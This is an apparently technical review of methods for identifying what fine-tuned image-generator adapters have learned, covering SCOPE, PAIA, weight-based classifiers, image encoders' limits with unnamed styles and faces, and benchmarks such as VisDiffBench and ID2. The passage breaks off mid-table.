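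3. It builds prompts from three items per group. Even ignoring their order, there are about 7.5 trillion combinations, so SCOPE uses an evolutionary search. It keeps a population of 48 prompts, swaps and replaces their parts for 100 generations, and favours those with high scores. It scores each prompt as a whole, because neighbouring words change how the encoder represents a word.

Both models then generate pictures for each shortlisted prompt using the same five seeds. SCOPE drops a prompt if the fine-tuned model's five pictures are less alike than the base model's. It ranks the remaining prompts by consensus plus half of distinctiveness. Consensus is how closely the fine-tuned model's pictures for a prompt resemble its pictures for the other remaining prompts. Distinctiveness is one minus the average similarity between the fine-tuned model's pictures for the prompt and the base model's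 pictures.

Suppose one prompt produces the same woman as most of the other prompts, with a consensus of 0.80 and a distinctiveness of 0.40. Another produces a strange pattern, with a consensus of 0.55 and a distinctiveness of 0.60. Their scores are 1.00 and 0.85, so SCOPE selects the woman, although the pattern is further from anything the base model generated.

The winning prompts are barely readable, so a reviewer needs to look mainly at the pictures. The prompt for a Brad Pitt adapter, for example, contained "braddepitt" among unrelated words.

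### SCOPE's results

Qiu and colleagues used the fine-tuned model to make one set of pictures with the discovered prompt and a reference set with the real trigger word. They measured success by the discrepancy between the sets, which is one minus the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the first set and the average embedding of the reference set, so lower is better. The table covers adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5 with readable trigger words, such as a person's name.

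| Method | Mean | Real people | Invented people | Anime characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | 0.114 | 0.078 | 0.178 | 0.123 |
| PEZ, given pictures of the subject | 0.183 | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.190 |
| VisDiff | 0.383 | 0.396 | 0.333 | 0.393 |
| SCOPE with randomly sampled words | 0.393 | 0.472 | 0.313 | 0.344 |
| DriftScope | 0.435 | 0.451 | 0.437 | 0.416 |
| CompCon | 0.475 | 0.543 | 0.462 | 0.404 |

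VisDiff, DriftScope and CompCon did about as badly as random words, but none of them was designed for this task. Qiu and colleagues gave VisDiff, which describes how two sets of images differ, pictures made from generic prompts, then used its descriptions as prompts. For DriftScope, which ranks words by how much fine-tuning affected them, they inserted the top words into templates. If a face appears only with its trigger word, neither method has much chance of finding it. The results are a good reason not to use these tools to look for a hidden subject, but they don't show that the tools describe differences badly.

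SCOPE's scores for real people may also be inflated. These people were all public figures, and the base model probably knew many of their names already. A prompt containing "brad" and "pitt" could therefore produce the right face with little help from the adapter. The invented people are a better test, and SCOPE's lead over PEZ was small for them.

Almost all of SCOPE's success comes from the weights. The mean discrepancy rose from 0.114 to 0.334 when Qiu and colleagues replaced the leading input directions with random ones, and to 0.398 when they used the weakest directions instead. It rose only to 0.130 when they skipped the comparison of pictures.

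One test removed consensus, so SCOPE ranked the remaining prompts only by how much their pictures differed from the base model's. The discrepancy was then 0.208, clearly worse than with no pictures. Choosing the largest difference therefore made the result worse, even among prompts that already aligned well with the adapter.

### Opaque triggers, styles and several subjects

To test concealment, Qiu and colleagues trained pairs of adapters on the same pictures, one with a person's name as the trigger word and the other with a meaningless string of letters and digits.

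| Subject and base model | Name as trigger | Meaningless trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Real people, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.078 | 0.224 |
| Invented people, Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.178 | 0.292 |
| Real people, SDXL | 0.111 | 0.204 |
| Invented people, SDXL | 0.212 | 0.358 |

In the SCOPE evaluation, 0.3 is the limit for a successful match, and the overall average with meaningless triggers, 0.252, is below it. But the mean was 0.358 for the hardest case, invented people on SDXL, so SCOPE probably failed for many of those ten adapters. SCOPE joins only alphabetic fragments, so it can't build a trigger word containing digits and has to find ordinary words with a similar effect.

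A maker could also train an adapter to evade SCOPE by spreading its strength evenly over many input directions. Qiu and colleagues tried this on 29 adapters. Of these, 25 could still generate their subject with the trigger word, and SCOPE missed only one of them. This is encouraging, but they tested only one version of the attack, on adapters with readable triggers.

Artistic styles were harder to identify than people, with mean discrepancies of 0.264 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.249 for SDXL. Part of this may come from the measure, because pictures in one style can show anything and so vary more around their average than pictures of one face. Subjects in the pictures can also come from the prompt rather than the training. The prompt for a watercolour adapter included "magical forest" and "snowball", and a reviewer could easily mistake the wintry forest for what the adapter was trained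 on.

Another possible reason is that SCOPE ignores the layers that hold most of the style. In the image network, it reads only cross-attention matrices, because the other layers receive the half-finished picture instead of the prompt. Liu, Takikawa and Jacobson (2024), in *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures*, trained 30 adapters on works by each of 140 artists and tested how well the weights alone could sort them by artist. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the feed-forward layers scored 0.965 and the self-attention layers 0.948, but the cross-attention layers scored only 0.673. However, each adapter had its own random trigger word, which would make the cross-attention weights differ even between adapters for the same artist.

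SCOPE returns a single subject, and Qiu and colleagues did not test adapters with several equally strong subjects. The consensus step would probably favor the subject that appears most often. If seven of the remaining prompts produced one person and three produced another, the second person's prompts would resemble fewer of the others and rank lower. Reading only the leading direction can also miss a second subject. Africa and colleagues analyzed a merger of two adapters whose directions are all at right angles. If the first adapter is three times as strong as the second, its direction leads until the second makes up 75% of the merger, at which point the second's direction abruptly takes the lead. An investigator who suspects a second subject should therefore examine more directions and the whole shortlist.

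The choice of base model is a more basic limitation. Qiu and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Those two families accounted for 22.5% of the adapters on the platform that Africa and colleagues surveyed, while FLUX accounted for 68.7%. On Civitai in May 2025, however, Liu and colleagues counted 56% for the two older families and 13% for FLUX.

### Checking for one named subject

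A moderator often has a narrower question, such as whether an adapter can draw a particular actress. PAIA, Yuan and colleagues' method, answers it without generating any pictures. It takes about ten existing pictures of the candidate, adds noise to them, and has both models predict the noise. For a prompt $t$, it computes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\epsilon_{\text{ft}}(x_s,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2-\lVert\epsilon_{\text{base}}(x_s,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2\big],$$

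which is the fine-tuned model's denoising error minus the base model's. Suppose the base model's error on pictures of the actress is 0.30 and the fine-tuned model's is 0.24. The difference is −0.06. If pictures of other actresses give differences of around −0.01, the fine-tuned model has probably learned this one. Subtracting the base model's error matters because some pictures are harder to denoise than others for any model.

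The investigator usually doesn't know the right prompt. This matters little in the late steps of generation, when the picture is nearly finished and the prompt has less influence on the network, so PAIA uses all the fine-tuned weights there. The early steps, which settle the picture's content, separate learned subjects from others more clearly but depend more on the prompt. For these steps, PAIA restores the base model's cross-attention weights, so that a wrong prompt distorts the result less, and keeps the other fine-tuned weights.

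To determine how low a difference has to be, PAIA computes the differences for 100 to 200 pictures of unrelated subjects from the same category, such as other celebrities. An outlier detector learns the normal range of these differences and flags candidates whose differences fall outside it. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, automatic captions worked almost as well as the original training prompts, and an empty prompt was only slightly worse.

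They give the number of models in their controlled tests as 320, although the groups they describe add up to 240. Accuracy was 92% for both celebrities and cartoon characters, compared with 75% and 77% for PEZ combined with an image classifier. Trigger words unrelated to the subject didn't hurt, and neither, for the most part, did teaching one adapter two or three subjects. The 690 adapters from Civitai gave these results:

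| Category | Adapters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 174 | 94.0% |
| Cartoons | 145 | 96.9% |
| Video games | 192 | 95.8% |
| Films | 179 | 92.7% |

Yuan and colleagues chose the most downloaded adapters and left out styles, so obscure or poorly trained adapters might give worse results. Many of the errors involved closely related subjects, such as two characters from *Star Wars*.

PAIA's main weakness is that it needs a list of candidates, with pictures of each. This makes it better suited to checking a suspected subject than to searching for an unknown one. In the controlled tests, the first candidate took about eight minutes and each further one about 54 seconds, so checking 1,000 celebrities would take around 15 hours per adapter. False alarms are a bigger problem. The published rates for celebrities imply 9 false alarms among 174 unrelated subjects, or about 5%. At that rate,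 a list of 1,000 names would produce about 50 wrong matches and at most a few right ones.

PAIA also doesn't distinguish the main subject from a side effect of training. If an adapter trained on an actor at film premieres has become better at denoising red carpets, PAIA could flag "red carpet" just as it flags the actor.

Qiu and colleagues compared SCOPE with their own reconstruction of PAIA, whose code is not public. For each adapter, each method had to accept the true subject and reject one other subject. SCOPE was 98.0% accurate and PAIA 95.1%. These figures are consistent with two mistakes by SCOPE and five by PAIA in 102 decisions about 51 adapters. That is too few mistakes to tell which method is more accurate, but SCOPE's result is more impressive because SCOPE searched without knowing the candidate subjects.

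The two methods work well together. A moderator can run SCOPE, recognise a face in its pictures, and then give PAIA other photographs of that person.

### Weights and pictures as evidence

Liu and colleagues compared the two kinds of evidence by sorting unseen adapters by artist, once using the weights and once using image embeddings of the paintings each adapter was trained on. The weights scored 0.965 and the best image encoder scored 0.890. For 25 architectural styles, the scores were 0.993 and 0.891. An outsider wouldn't have the training pictures, and when Liu and colleagues used generated pictures to look up similar adapters, the image encoders did even worse. Prompts about an artist's usual subjects produced pictures closer to the real paintings than generic prompts did, but writing them requires knowing the artist. Generating the pictures for the artists' adapters also took about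 210 hours on a graphics processor.

The comparison somewhat favours the method that uses weights, because every adapter had the same base model, rank and training settings. Adapters from a public site differ in all of these. Image embeddings don't have this problem, since pictures from FLUX and SDXL go through the same encoder.

Africa and colleagues varied the training settings, including the rank, and still identified the kind of subject. They used the leading output direction because the adapter's change should be much the same whatever the trigger word, which determines when the change takes effect. Their classifier scored 0.979 with output directions and 0.822 with input directions. SCOPE has to use the input directions to find words, which may be why meaningless triggers affect it so much.

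The paper tested this on 60 adapters trained to produce faces of a certain age group only when the prompt included the trigger "sks person", with regularization to hide what they had learned. The AUROC for identifying the age group was 0.83, against 1.00 for adapters that didn't hide it. The paper compares 0.83 with a chance level of 0.33, but chance for an AUROC is 0.5, so the result is good, though not quite as strong as that comparison suggests. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 for children to 0.68 for youths, the in-between group.

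A classifier like this may partly recognise where the training pictures came from. When Africa and colleagues trained it on birds from one photograph collection and tested it on birds from another, the AUROC was 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which collection they trained on. It was 0.957 when they pooled the collections.

*Adapters as Data* provides a different kind of evidence by changing the weights directly. It uses 5,734 face adapters with labels such as "bald" and "eyeglasses" to find a direction in the weights for each attribute. Adding more and more of the "bald" direction to an adapter made the person's hairline recede and then vanish, while the rest of the face stayed the same. The directions for sex and eyeglasses also worked well, but the one for an oval face did almost nothing. The experiment shows that specific changes to the weights produce specific changes in the pictures, whereas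 a classifier shows only that weights and subjects are correlated. It covers only synthetic faces on one base model, and nobody has shown that similar directions exist for arbitrary subjects.

The same study also added random noise to the weights, which makers might do to disguise their adapters. With noise at 0.75 times the weights' standard deviation, most faces turned into texture. Africa and colleagues' classifier still had an AUROC of 0.985 with noise as large as the weights themselves. The two studies used different adapters and scaled the noise differently, but a maker who tried this would probably ruin the adapter before hiding its subject.

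Combining evidence from the adapter's weights and the network's internal activity works better than using either alone. Africa and colleagues added a second classifier, which runs the fine-tuned model with an empty prompt and classifies the activity inside the network. On 860 adapters, the weight classifier scored 0.975, the activity classifier scored 0.986, and the two together scored up to 0.995.

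### When only the outputs are available

If a fine-tuned model runs behind a website, an investigator can't access its weights to compute singular vectors or denoising errors. Lacking the weights matters most when the investigator has no particular subject in mind. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison, the methods that relied on images and had no example of the subject did no better than random words, except for VisDiff, which did negligibly better.

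Identifying the subject is easier when the investigator already has a candidate in mind. PEZ needs only pictures of that candidate. It searches for words whose CLIP embedding matches the pictures, and the investigator then gives those words to the fine-tuned model. PEZ's discrepancy of 0.183 and accuracy of about 75% are far better than nothing. The investigator should also give the same words to the base model, because it may already be able to draw the candidate if they are a celebrity.

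Candidates can also come from the sample pictures on the model's page and any listed trigger words. When none of these brings out a subject, little can be concluded about the model. Qiu and colleagues warn that even with full access to the weights, a failed search is not evidence that an adapter is harmless.

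## Showing the difference with images where words fail

A list such as "vibrant" 0.50 and "abstract" 0.51 gives a fair idea of a change in style. If a model has learned one woman's face, the list might be "dark-haired", "narrow-faced" and "smiling", words that fit millions of people. A few pictures of her are far more informative.

Brushwork is hard to describe for the same reason. Isaac Levitan and Ivan Shishkin both painted Russian forests in the nineteenth century. *When Style Similarity Scores Fail* (Frochte, 2026) describes Levitan's colours as softer and his handling as looser, and Shishkin's trees as botanically precise. That is a good description, but "soft" and "loose" also fit many other painters. Textures such as weathered skin or tree bark come in many varieties that have no names. An artist's habits of composition, such as where the horizon sits or how much empty space surrounds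 a figure, usually take a paragraph to describe, but FineXL's descriptions are meant to be single adjectives or simple phrases.

A description can fail because the language has no word for what changed, or because the encoder or VLM doesn't detect the change. If only the word is missing, an encoder can still pick out pictures that show the change. If the encoder misses the change, people have to look for it themselves.

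### Faces and painters without a name

In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether VLMs depend on having a name for what they see. They showed a VLM one face and asked which of four others belonged to the same person, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. They also compared the VLM's internal representations of the faces, without asking it for an answer.

| VLM | Faces | Correct answers | Correct by internal comparison |
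|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion weights | celebrities it recognises | 77.1% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion weights | unknown | 41.1% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion weights | celebrities it recognises | 83.9% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion weights | unknown | 65.7% | 74.1% |

The smaller model's representations contained a lot of information about unknown faces that didn't reach its answers. For the larger model, the gap between the two columns was about the same for known and unknown faces, so the lack of a name doesn't explain the gap. The internal comparison was also less accurate for unknown faces, which suggests the models represented those faces less distinctly.

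Names had a clearer effect with simple shapes. The larger model correctly matched 99.7% of familiar shapes, such as stars and circles, but only 57.1% of random squiggles. The internal comparison got 86.1% of the squiggles right. Teaching the models arbitrary names for the squiggles, such as "Mary" or "cup", closed much of the gap. A trigger word such as "mira_01" is also an arbitrary name. The image generator has learned which face it refers to, but a person reading it needs pictures to learn that.

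The researchers ran a similar test with paintings. They asked which of four paintings was in the same style as a fifth, and counted the one by the same painter as correct. When the larger model reasoned step by step, it was right 73.0% of the time for painters it could name and 37.2% of the time for the others. Its accuracy on the unfamiliar painters rose to 47.8% when it answered immediately, apparently because describing an unfamiliar style in words made it less accurate. This is a problem for explaining fine-tuned models, because many of them imitate illustrators that a VLM doesn't recognize.

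The internal comparison found the right painting for 51.2% of the unfamiliar painters, so a missing name is probably only part of the difficulty. Shahgir and colleagues point out, though, that their comparison method may be too simple to capture style. The models are also small, and the best current VLMs may do better. Still, *CArtBench* (2026) tested nine VLMs on telling authentic Chinese artworks from visually similar ones, and they scored close to chance.

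### What image encoders register

CLIP and similar encoders seem to recognise styles well partly because they recognise individual artists. Ashton (2026), in *Style or Signature?*, classified 320 paintings from four movements, ten by each of 32 artists, using each painting's five nearest neighbours in CLIP's embedding space. This gave the right movement 87% of the time. When the painter's other works were excluded from the neighbours, accuracy fell to 77% overall, and from 71% to 51% for Surrealism. Three other encoders showed the same pattern.

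Two of the painters illustrate the two ways a description can fail. CLIP's nearest neighbours identified Arshile Gorky as the artist of 90% of his paintings, but placed only 20% of them in Abstract Expressionism when his other works were removed. CLIP evidently captures something distinctive about Gorky's work that the name of his movement doesn't convey. André Masson's paintings were hard to place in Surrealism (20%) and hard to recognise as his (30%), so CLIP may not capture what makes them distinctive.

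Frochte tested encoders on 1,799 works by 91 artists and counted the artists whose works typically scored as more similar to another artist's works than to one another. One encoder, CSD, was trained on paintings labelled by artist. The correction in the last column reduces a similarity score if the images are close to many others. For example, Francisco Goya's works cluster so densely that several landscape and Romantic painters, whose works are more spread out, appear close to him.

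| Encoder | Artists confused with another | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 13 | 2 |
| CSD | 15 | 4 |
| CLIP | 16 | 1 |
| DINOv2 | 38 | 19 |

Most of the confusion with the first three encoders therefore came from how the scores were computed, since the embeddings contained the information needed to tell the artists apart. The remaining mistakes mostly involved painters from the same tradition.

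The correction helped less with generated pictures. Frochte trained LoRA adapters for FLUX on individual artists and measured the results with CSD. Only 5 of 60 pictures from the Levitan adapter scored closer to Levitan's paintings than to Shishkin's, and the correction raised this to 6. For Frederic Leighton, compared with John William Godward, the count rose from 0 to 3 of 57. The correction worked much better for the Japanese artist Kawanabe Kyōsai, raising the count from 7 to 47 of 60. The Levitan and Leighton adapters may have learned their styles imperfectly, but the two painters' own works cause the same confusion, so the encoder is probably part of the cause. In such cases Frochte recommends that people compare the pictures with reference works.

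Automatic scores also agree poorly with people's judgments of style. In *StyleJudge*, Lokesh, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected human ratings of pictures restyled by a program and compared them with automatic scores. Across 728 pictures, the correlation with human ratings was 0.168 for CLIP similarity and 0.041 for a classic measure of texture. Their own VLM, which is given two examples of the intended style before it scores a picture, reached 0.291.

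LPIPS, which measures visual difference, had a correlation of −0.404 with the ratings when less change was scored as better. With the sign reversed, the amount of change predicted the ratings better than StyleJudge did, though LPIPS can't show whether the change was in the right style. The ratings were probably noisy. Only one person rated each picture, and two raters' scores correlated at just 0.25 in a small pilot study, so even a perfect measure might not have scored much higher.

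### Finding typical details

If a change has no name, a program can look for small pieces of pictures that show it. Siglidis, Holynski and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Data Mining Tools*, do this for labelled collections, such as 10,130 photographs of cars sorted by decade. Their method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the collection, with captions made from the labels, such as "A car from the 1920s."
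2. Add noise to a photograph and have the fine-tuned model predict that noise twice, once with the full caption and once with a neutral one, such as "A car."
3. Compute how much the label reduces the denoising error in each part of the photograph. This is the typicality score.
4. Take the five most typical patches that don't overlap from each photograph, and keep the 1,000 most typical overall.
5. Sort these into 32 clusters of similar patches, using the fine-tuned model's internal features, and rank the clusters by their median typicality.

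For a photograph $x$ with label $c$, the typicality is

$$T(x\mid c)=\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon,s}\big[L_s(x,\epsilon,\varnothing)-L_s(x,\epsilon,c)\big],$$

where $L_s$ is the squared denoising error at noise level $s$ and $\varnothing$ is the neutral caption. If the error on a patch is 0.29 with the neutral caption and 0.21 with the label, the patch has a typicality of 0.08.

Both predictions come from the fine-tuned model. The base model is only the starting point for training and does not appear in the formula. As a check, the researchers also computed typicality with the base model. On chest X-rays, they measured how well the typical areas matched the regions experts had marked as diseased. The score rose from 3.2% before fine-tuning to 9.6% after, a clear improvement but still a poor match.

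The resulting clusters are easy to understand. They include running boards on cars of the 1920s, aviator goggles in portraits from the same decade, and post boxes in American street views. But some clusters mix unrelated things, and others show scanning marks or traces of image processing. These marks are typical of the collection, so they would be worth reporting if a fine-tuned model had learned to reproduce them.

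Typicality shows what a model associates with a label, which is not always what fine-tuning changed. Suppose all the portraits in a collection are grainy, but only those from the 1920s include goggles. The errors might be:

| Patch | Base model, with label | Fine-tuned, neutral caption | Fine-tuned, with label | Typicality | Improvement over base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goggles | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
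| Grain | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The grain has a typicality of zero because the fine-tuned model predicts it whatever the caption. Finding the grain requires subtracting the fine-tuned model's error from the base model's, much as PAIA does for whole pictures.

Someone outside the project usually has no training pictures to search. They could instead generate pictures with the fine-tuned model and search those, using the trigger word as the label. They could then repeat the search using the improvement over the base model. Siglidis and colleagues tested neither search, and both require the weights. Small patches can't show composition, so they are better suited to textures and objects.

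### Clusters that need a caption

People don't always see what the pictures in a cluster have in common. In *Does AI See like Art Historians?*, Limpijankit, Alshomary and colleagues (2026) extracted 128 visual concepts from a VLM's representations of artworks and showed six art historians 24 patches for each. The historians rated 93 of the concepts at least 3 out of 5 for coherence, but only 60 at 4 or 5, and their agreement was moderate. One concept consisted mainly of black-and-white illustrations by Gustave Doré. The VLM used it to classify a colour painting by Dante Gabriel Rossetti as Romantic, and the historians did not immediately see the connection.

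Wang and Gao use a similar problem to argue for explanations in words. If a model has learned to produce more motion blur, a program can pick out the blurred pictures, but people looking at them may not notice that blur is what they share. Shown a blurred cyclist, dog and train, they might instead conclude that the common feature is "movement" or "outdoor scenes". The example comes from van Noord's *Prototype-based Dataset Comparison* (2023), which presents a method for finding recurring visual patterns in image collections.

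The objection is plausible, but Wang and Gao did not test it on viewers. Van Noord identifies the blur in the caption, so it is possible to see. Matched pairs should make it much easier to notice, because a sharp cyclist beside a blurred one in the same scene draws attention to the blur, and adding the words "motion blur" makes it easier still.

Limpijankit and colleagues found a promising way to write such captions automatically. A model describes each of the most typical patches, and a language model summarises the descriptions. These captions won 92% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.4, against 39% and 49% for two methods that choose phrases by CLIP similarity. A person should still check the captions against the pictures. The VLM in the study relied heavily on subject matter, for instance associating trees with Romanticism, and a caption could likewise present a frequent subject as a style.

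### Dorothea Lange and the base model

Two images in Aperture's *How Can Image-Makers Open Up AI’s Mysterious “Black Box”?* show how much a list of adjectives can leave out. The art historian Noam Elcott and the technologist Tim Trombley trained a LoRA adapter for SDXL on about 1,000 of Dorothea Lange's photographs of rural poverty during the Great Depression. They then prompted the base model and the fine-tuned model for a Lange photograph of a mother and child on the back of a truck.

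The base model's picture looks like a publicity still from an old Hollywood film, with airbrushed skin, a wide white smile and clean clothes. The fine-tuned model's picture looks convincingly like Lange's work, although it has too many hands and too few arms. A VLM might describe the difference as "gritty", "documentary" and "sombre". Those words are reasonable, but they would fit almost any photographer of the Depression, and they don't convey how the faces, clothes and light combine to resemble Lange's pictures in particular. "Black-and-white", the most obvious description of her work, would not be a difference, because the base model's picture is also black-and-white.

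Elcott and Trombley's own account has the same limitation. They describe the base model's picture in detail, but mainly say that the fine-tuned model's picture feels like Lange. Her name conveys the style very well to readers who know her photographs, but other readers need to see the pictures.

One pair is weak evidence about the adapter, however. The article does not say whether the two pictures used the same seed, so the poses and perhaps the expressions may differ by chance. Other experiments in the article kept the seed and prompt fixed and compared portraits of a banker, a doctor and a lawyer from three stages of training. The first stage tended to produce women and the second men, and the article reports finding nothing in the training process to explain this. Someone who saw just one of these stages might conclude that Lange's photographs had taught the model to change people's sex.

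### Combining words, scores and pairs

Words and levels should come first, because people can read them quickly and search for them across thousands of models. Matched pairs can then show what each word means for this particular model, and what the words leave out. The investigator should decide how to choose the pairs before looking at any pictures. With 200 matched pairs, a sensible selection would be:

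- **Six pairs drawn at random.** These show what a user will typically get. They can also reveal changes that the encoder doesn't register, which no selection based on embeddings would find reliably.
- **Three pairs for each important word.** For "grainy", project each pair's embedding difference onto the concept vector, sort the pairs by the result, and show numbers 20, 100 and 180. This gives a weak, a typical and a strong example. Showing only the strongest would exaggerate the change.
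- **Six pairs for what the words miss.** Use half of the prompts to compute the residual $R$, the part of the mean embedding shift that the words leave unexplained. Then, from the other half, choose the pairs whose differences $d_i$ have the highest values of

$$q_i=\frac{d_i\cdot R}{\lVert R\rVert}.$$

Part of the residual comes from the imperfect match between text and image embeddings, so this last group may show nothing new. If the pairs do share something visible, the investigator can try to name it. If no name fits, it is better to present the pictures without a description than to add a vague adjective.

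A learned face needs a different layout, because a single pair would only show two different women. One row can show the fine-tuned model's pictures for six seeds, all with the trigger word, and a second row can show the base model's pictures for the same prompts and seeds. If the same woman appears throughout the first row but not the second, the viewer can see that the model has learned her face. Rows of small, uncropped pictures also work well for composition, since a tendency to place figures low in the frame is visible only across several pictures.

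If the adapter's strength is adjustable, a strip of pictures generated from the same seed at strengths from 0% to 100% is a useful addition. Aperture includes a grid like this, with strength increasing from left to right and training stage from top to bottom. The grid shows which parts of a portrait change first and at what point the picture starts to degrade.

The investigator should state how many pairs they generated and how they chose the ones on display, and should keep images with malformed hands. They can add a few especially clear examples if they label them as such. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022), which used pairs of pictures to teach people to tell bird species apart, reports results both for randomly selected pairs and for pairs chosen because they showed its method's largest improvement.

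## Testing whether an explanation is right

Looking at a few outputs is a poor test of an explanation, because words such as "dreamy" or "cinematic" fit so many pictures. Researchers therefore test their methods on cases where they already know the answer. Some collect image sets with a planted difference, some give one generator two versions of each prompt, and some fine-tune models by known amounts. Researchers can also use adapters with a known training subject, as Qiu and colleagues did to test SCOPE, but then they know only what the adapter's maker meant to teach it.

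### Image sets with a planted difference

VisDiffBench, the benchmark that Dunlap and colleagues built for VisDiff, contains 187 pairs of image sets. For each of 150 pairs, GPT-4 wrote two short descriptions that differ in one respect, such as "dogs playing in a park" and "cats playing in a park". The researchers then downloaded the top 100 Bing image results for each description. The other 37 pairs compare ordinary photographs with pictures of similar things in a particular style or setting, such as sketches, embroidery or fog. These 37 are the most similar to the change that fine-tuning for a style produces.

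GPT-4 compares each of VisDiff's descriptions with the planted difference and awards 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 otherwise.

| Image sets | Top description | Best of the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, such as dogs and cats | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Medium, such as SUVs and sedans | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Hard, such as Rolex and Omega watches | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Changes of style or setting | 0.78 | 0.96 |

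The last column makes the method look better than it is, because picking the best of five descriptions requires knowing the answer. Someone investigating an unfamiliar model would have five descriptions and no way to tell which was right.

People checked the planted answers, with three annotations for each pair. They judged 96% of the answers correct and 93% the best description of the difference. Before seeing the answer, they wrote down the same difference 76% of the time. VisDiff's top description scores about 0.75 on average over all 187 pairs, which is roughly as good as a person, although the two figures were scored differently.

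GPT-4 is a reasonable judge. On 200 descriptions, its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the average of four people's scores, compared with 0.14 for BLEU-4, a standard measure of word overlap. GPT-4 does make mistakes. For example, it gave "green apples" half marks when the planted difference was between green and red apples in a basket.

A bigger limitation is that the judge checks descriptions only against the planted answer. Two web searches can return pictures that also differ in unplanned ways. If the Rolex results happened to include more advertisements, a description that said so would be true but score zero. The top-five score, in contrast, is too lenient, because four false descriptions don't lower the score if the fifth is correct.

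Dunlap and colleagues also tested VisDiff on noisier data by swapping images between the two sets in the 50 hardest pairs. When 30% of each set came from the other, the score for the top description fell only from 0.63 to 0.49. When half did, the sets no longer differed and the score fell to nearly zero. This shows that VisDiff stopped reporting the planted difference, but it may still have reported others. Its significance threshold of 0.05 lets through about one in 20 false candidates, which could mean one or two of the 30 it usually tests.

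Other researchers have adopted the same design. *RadDiff* (2026) uses 57 pairs of radiology image sets with expert-validated differences, and Truetsch and colleagues built a version for street scenes. Riccio and colleagues used VisDiff's benchmark to test their descriptions of image sets. When they gave VisDiff's proposer these descriptions instead of captions of individual images, results improved in five of six comparisons.

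Such benchmarks test only part of what a method must do to explain a fine-tuned model. Each pair has one planted difference, which is either present or absent, so a method never has to separate differences that occur together, such as "vibrant" and "abstract", or measure how strong a difference is. Most of the pictures also come from the web, without the matched prompts and seeds that make it easier to compare a fine-tuned model with its base.

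### Altered prompts in one generator

*Discovering Divergent Representations between Text-to-Image Models* tests CompCon on generated images. Its benchmark, ID2 (Input-Dependent Differences), has 60 cases, each linking a kind of prompt to a visual attribute. In one case, peaceful scenes are linked to neon colours. GPT-4o writes prompts about peaceful scenes, such as a quiet lake at dawn, and a second version of each that adds neon colours. A fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 generates images from both sets of prompts. The two sets of images stand in for the outputs of two models, one of which adds neon colours to peaceful scenes even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

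Each case has 50 such prompts, with three pairs of images per prompt. It also has distractor pairs from 200 unrelated prompts. The two images in each distractor pair share a prompt and differ only in their seed, so a method has to find the planted difference among many accidental ones.

GPT-4o scores the results on the same three-step scale as VisDiffBench. The first two columns show scores for naming the attribute, and the last two show scores for describing the prompts that bring it out.

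| Method | Attribute, top 1 | Attribute, top 5 | Prompts, top 1 | Prompts, top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCon | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| VisDiff | 0.47 | 0.62 | – | – |
| Word frequencies in captions or prompts | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o reading captions | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

CompCon's lead over VisDiff in naming the attribute is equivalent to about eight of the 60 cases when only the top description counts, but fewer than four when the top five count. GPT-4o, in the last row, did poorly. Given 50 prompts and captions of both sets of images, it often named differences unrelated to the planted one. A language model's summary of captions is therefore not a safe explanation unless it is checked against the images.

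Four PhD students checked a sample of the cases, giving 40 annotations. They confirmed that the attribute was visible in all 40, and in 36 the description of the difference they had written before seeing the answer matched it. For the prompts, they confirmed the answer in 39 annotations and had written a matching description in 34. Three people also scored 25 predictions using the same instructions as the judge, GPT-4o. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, they agreed with the judge at 0.635 and with one another at 0.667. The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, although 25 predictions is a small sample.

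GPT-4o helped write the answers, proposes attributes for CompCon and judges the results, so it could favour its own vocabulary at every stage. The researchers' tests with other models suggest this effect is small, because CompCon still scored 0.56 when an open model, IDEFICS, proposed the attributes. When a small Llama model also replaced GPT-4o as the language model, the score fell to 0.39. The paper describes this fully open version as still better than the other methods, but VisDiff scored higher, at 0.47.

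The invented attributes mentioned earlier were five random ones that the researchers tried on ten of these cases. They scored at most 1%, against 15% for real attributes. This test is useful but easy, because a random attribute is probably missing from both sets of images. CLIP is more likely to make a mistake on an attribute that appears equally in both sets, as it did with "formal attire" in one of CompCon's reported errors.

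ID2 is closer to a comparison of two generators than VisDiffBench is. But it includes only attributes that a generator can draw from a prompt, so it can't test how a method would handle an unfamiliar face or a kind of brushwork that has no name. Both sets of images also come from the same weights, so they contain no side effects of fine-tuning for a method to find.

### Models fine-tuned by known amounts

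Wang and Gao test FineXL on models that they fine-tuned themselves. They produced ten levels of one style by varying the number of training steps. Each method has to put the ten models in order, and its error is the average number of places by which it misplaces a model.

This number is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would achieve. If a method puts $n$ models in random order, the model that belongs in place $i$ is equally likely to land in any place $j$. The average error is then

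$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}|i-j|=\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{d=1}^{n-1}d\,(n-d)=\frac{n^2-1}{3n}.$$

The middle step groups the terms by their distance $d$. There are $n-d$ pairs of places $d$ apart, and each pair counts twice. For ten levels the result is 99/30, or 3.3. A single random ordering will typically come within about 0.7 of that.

| Method | Synthetic styles | Style transfer | WikiArt |
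|---|---|---|---|
| FineXL | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
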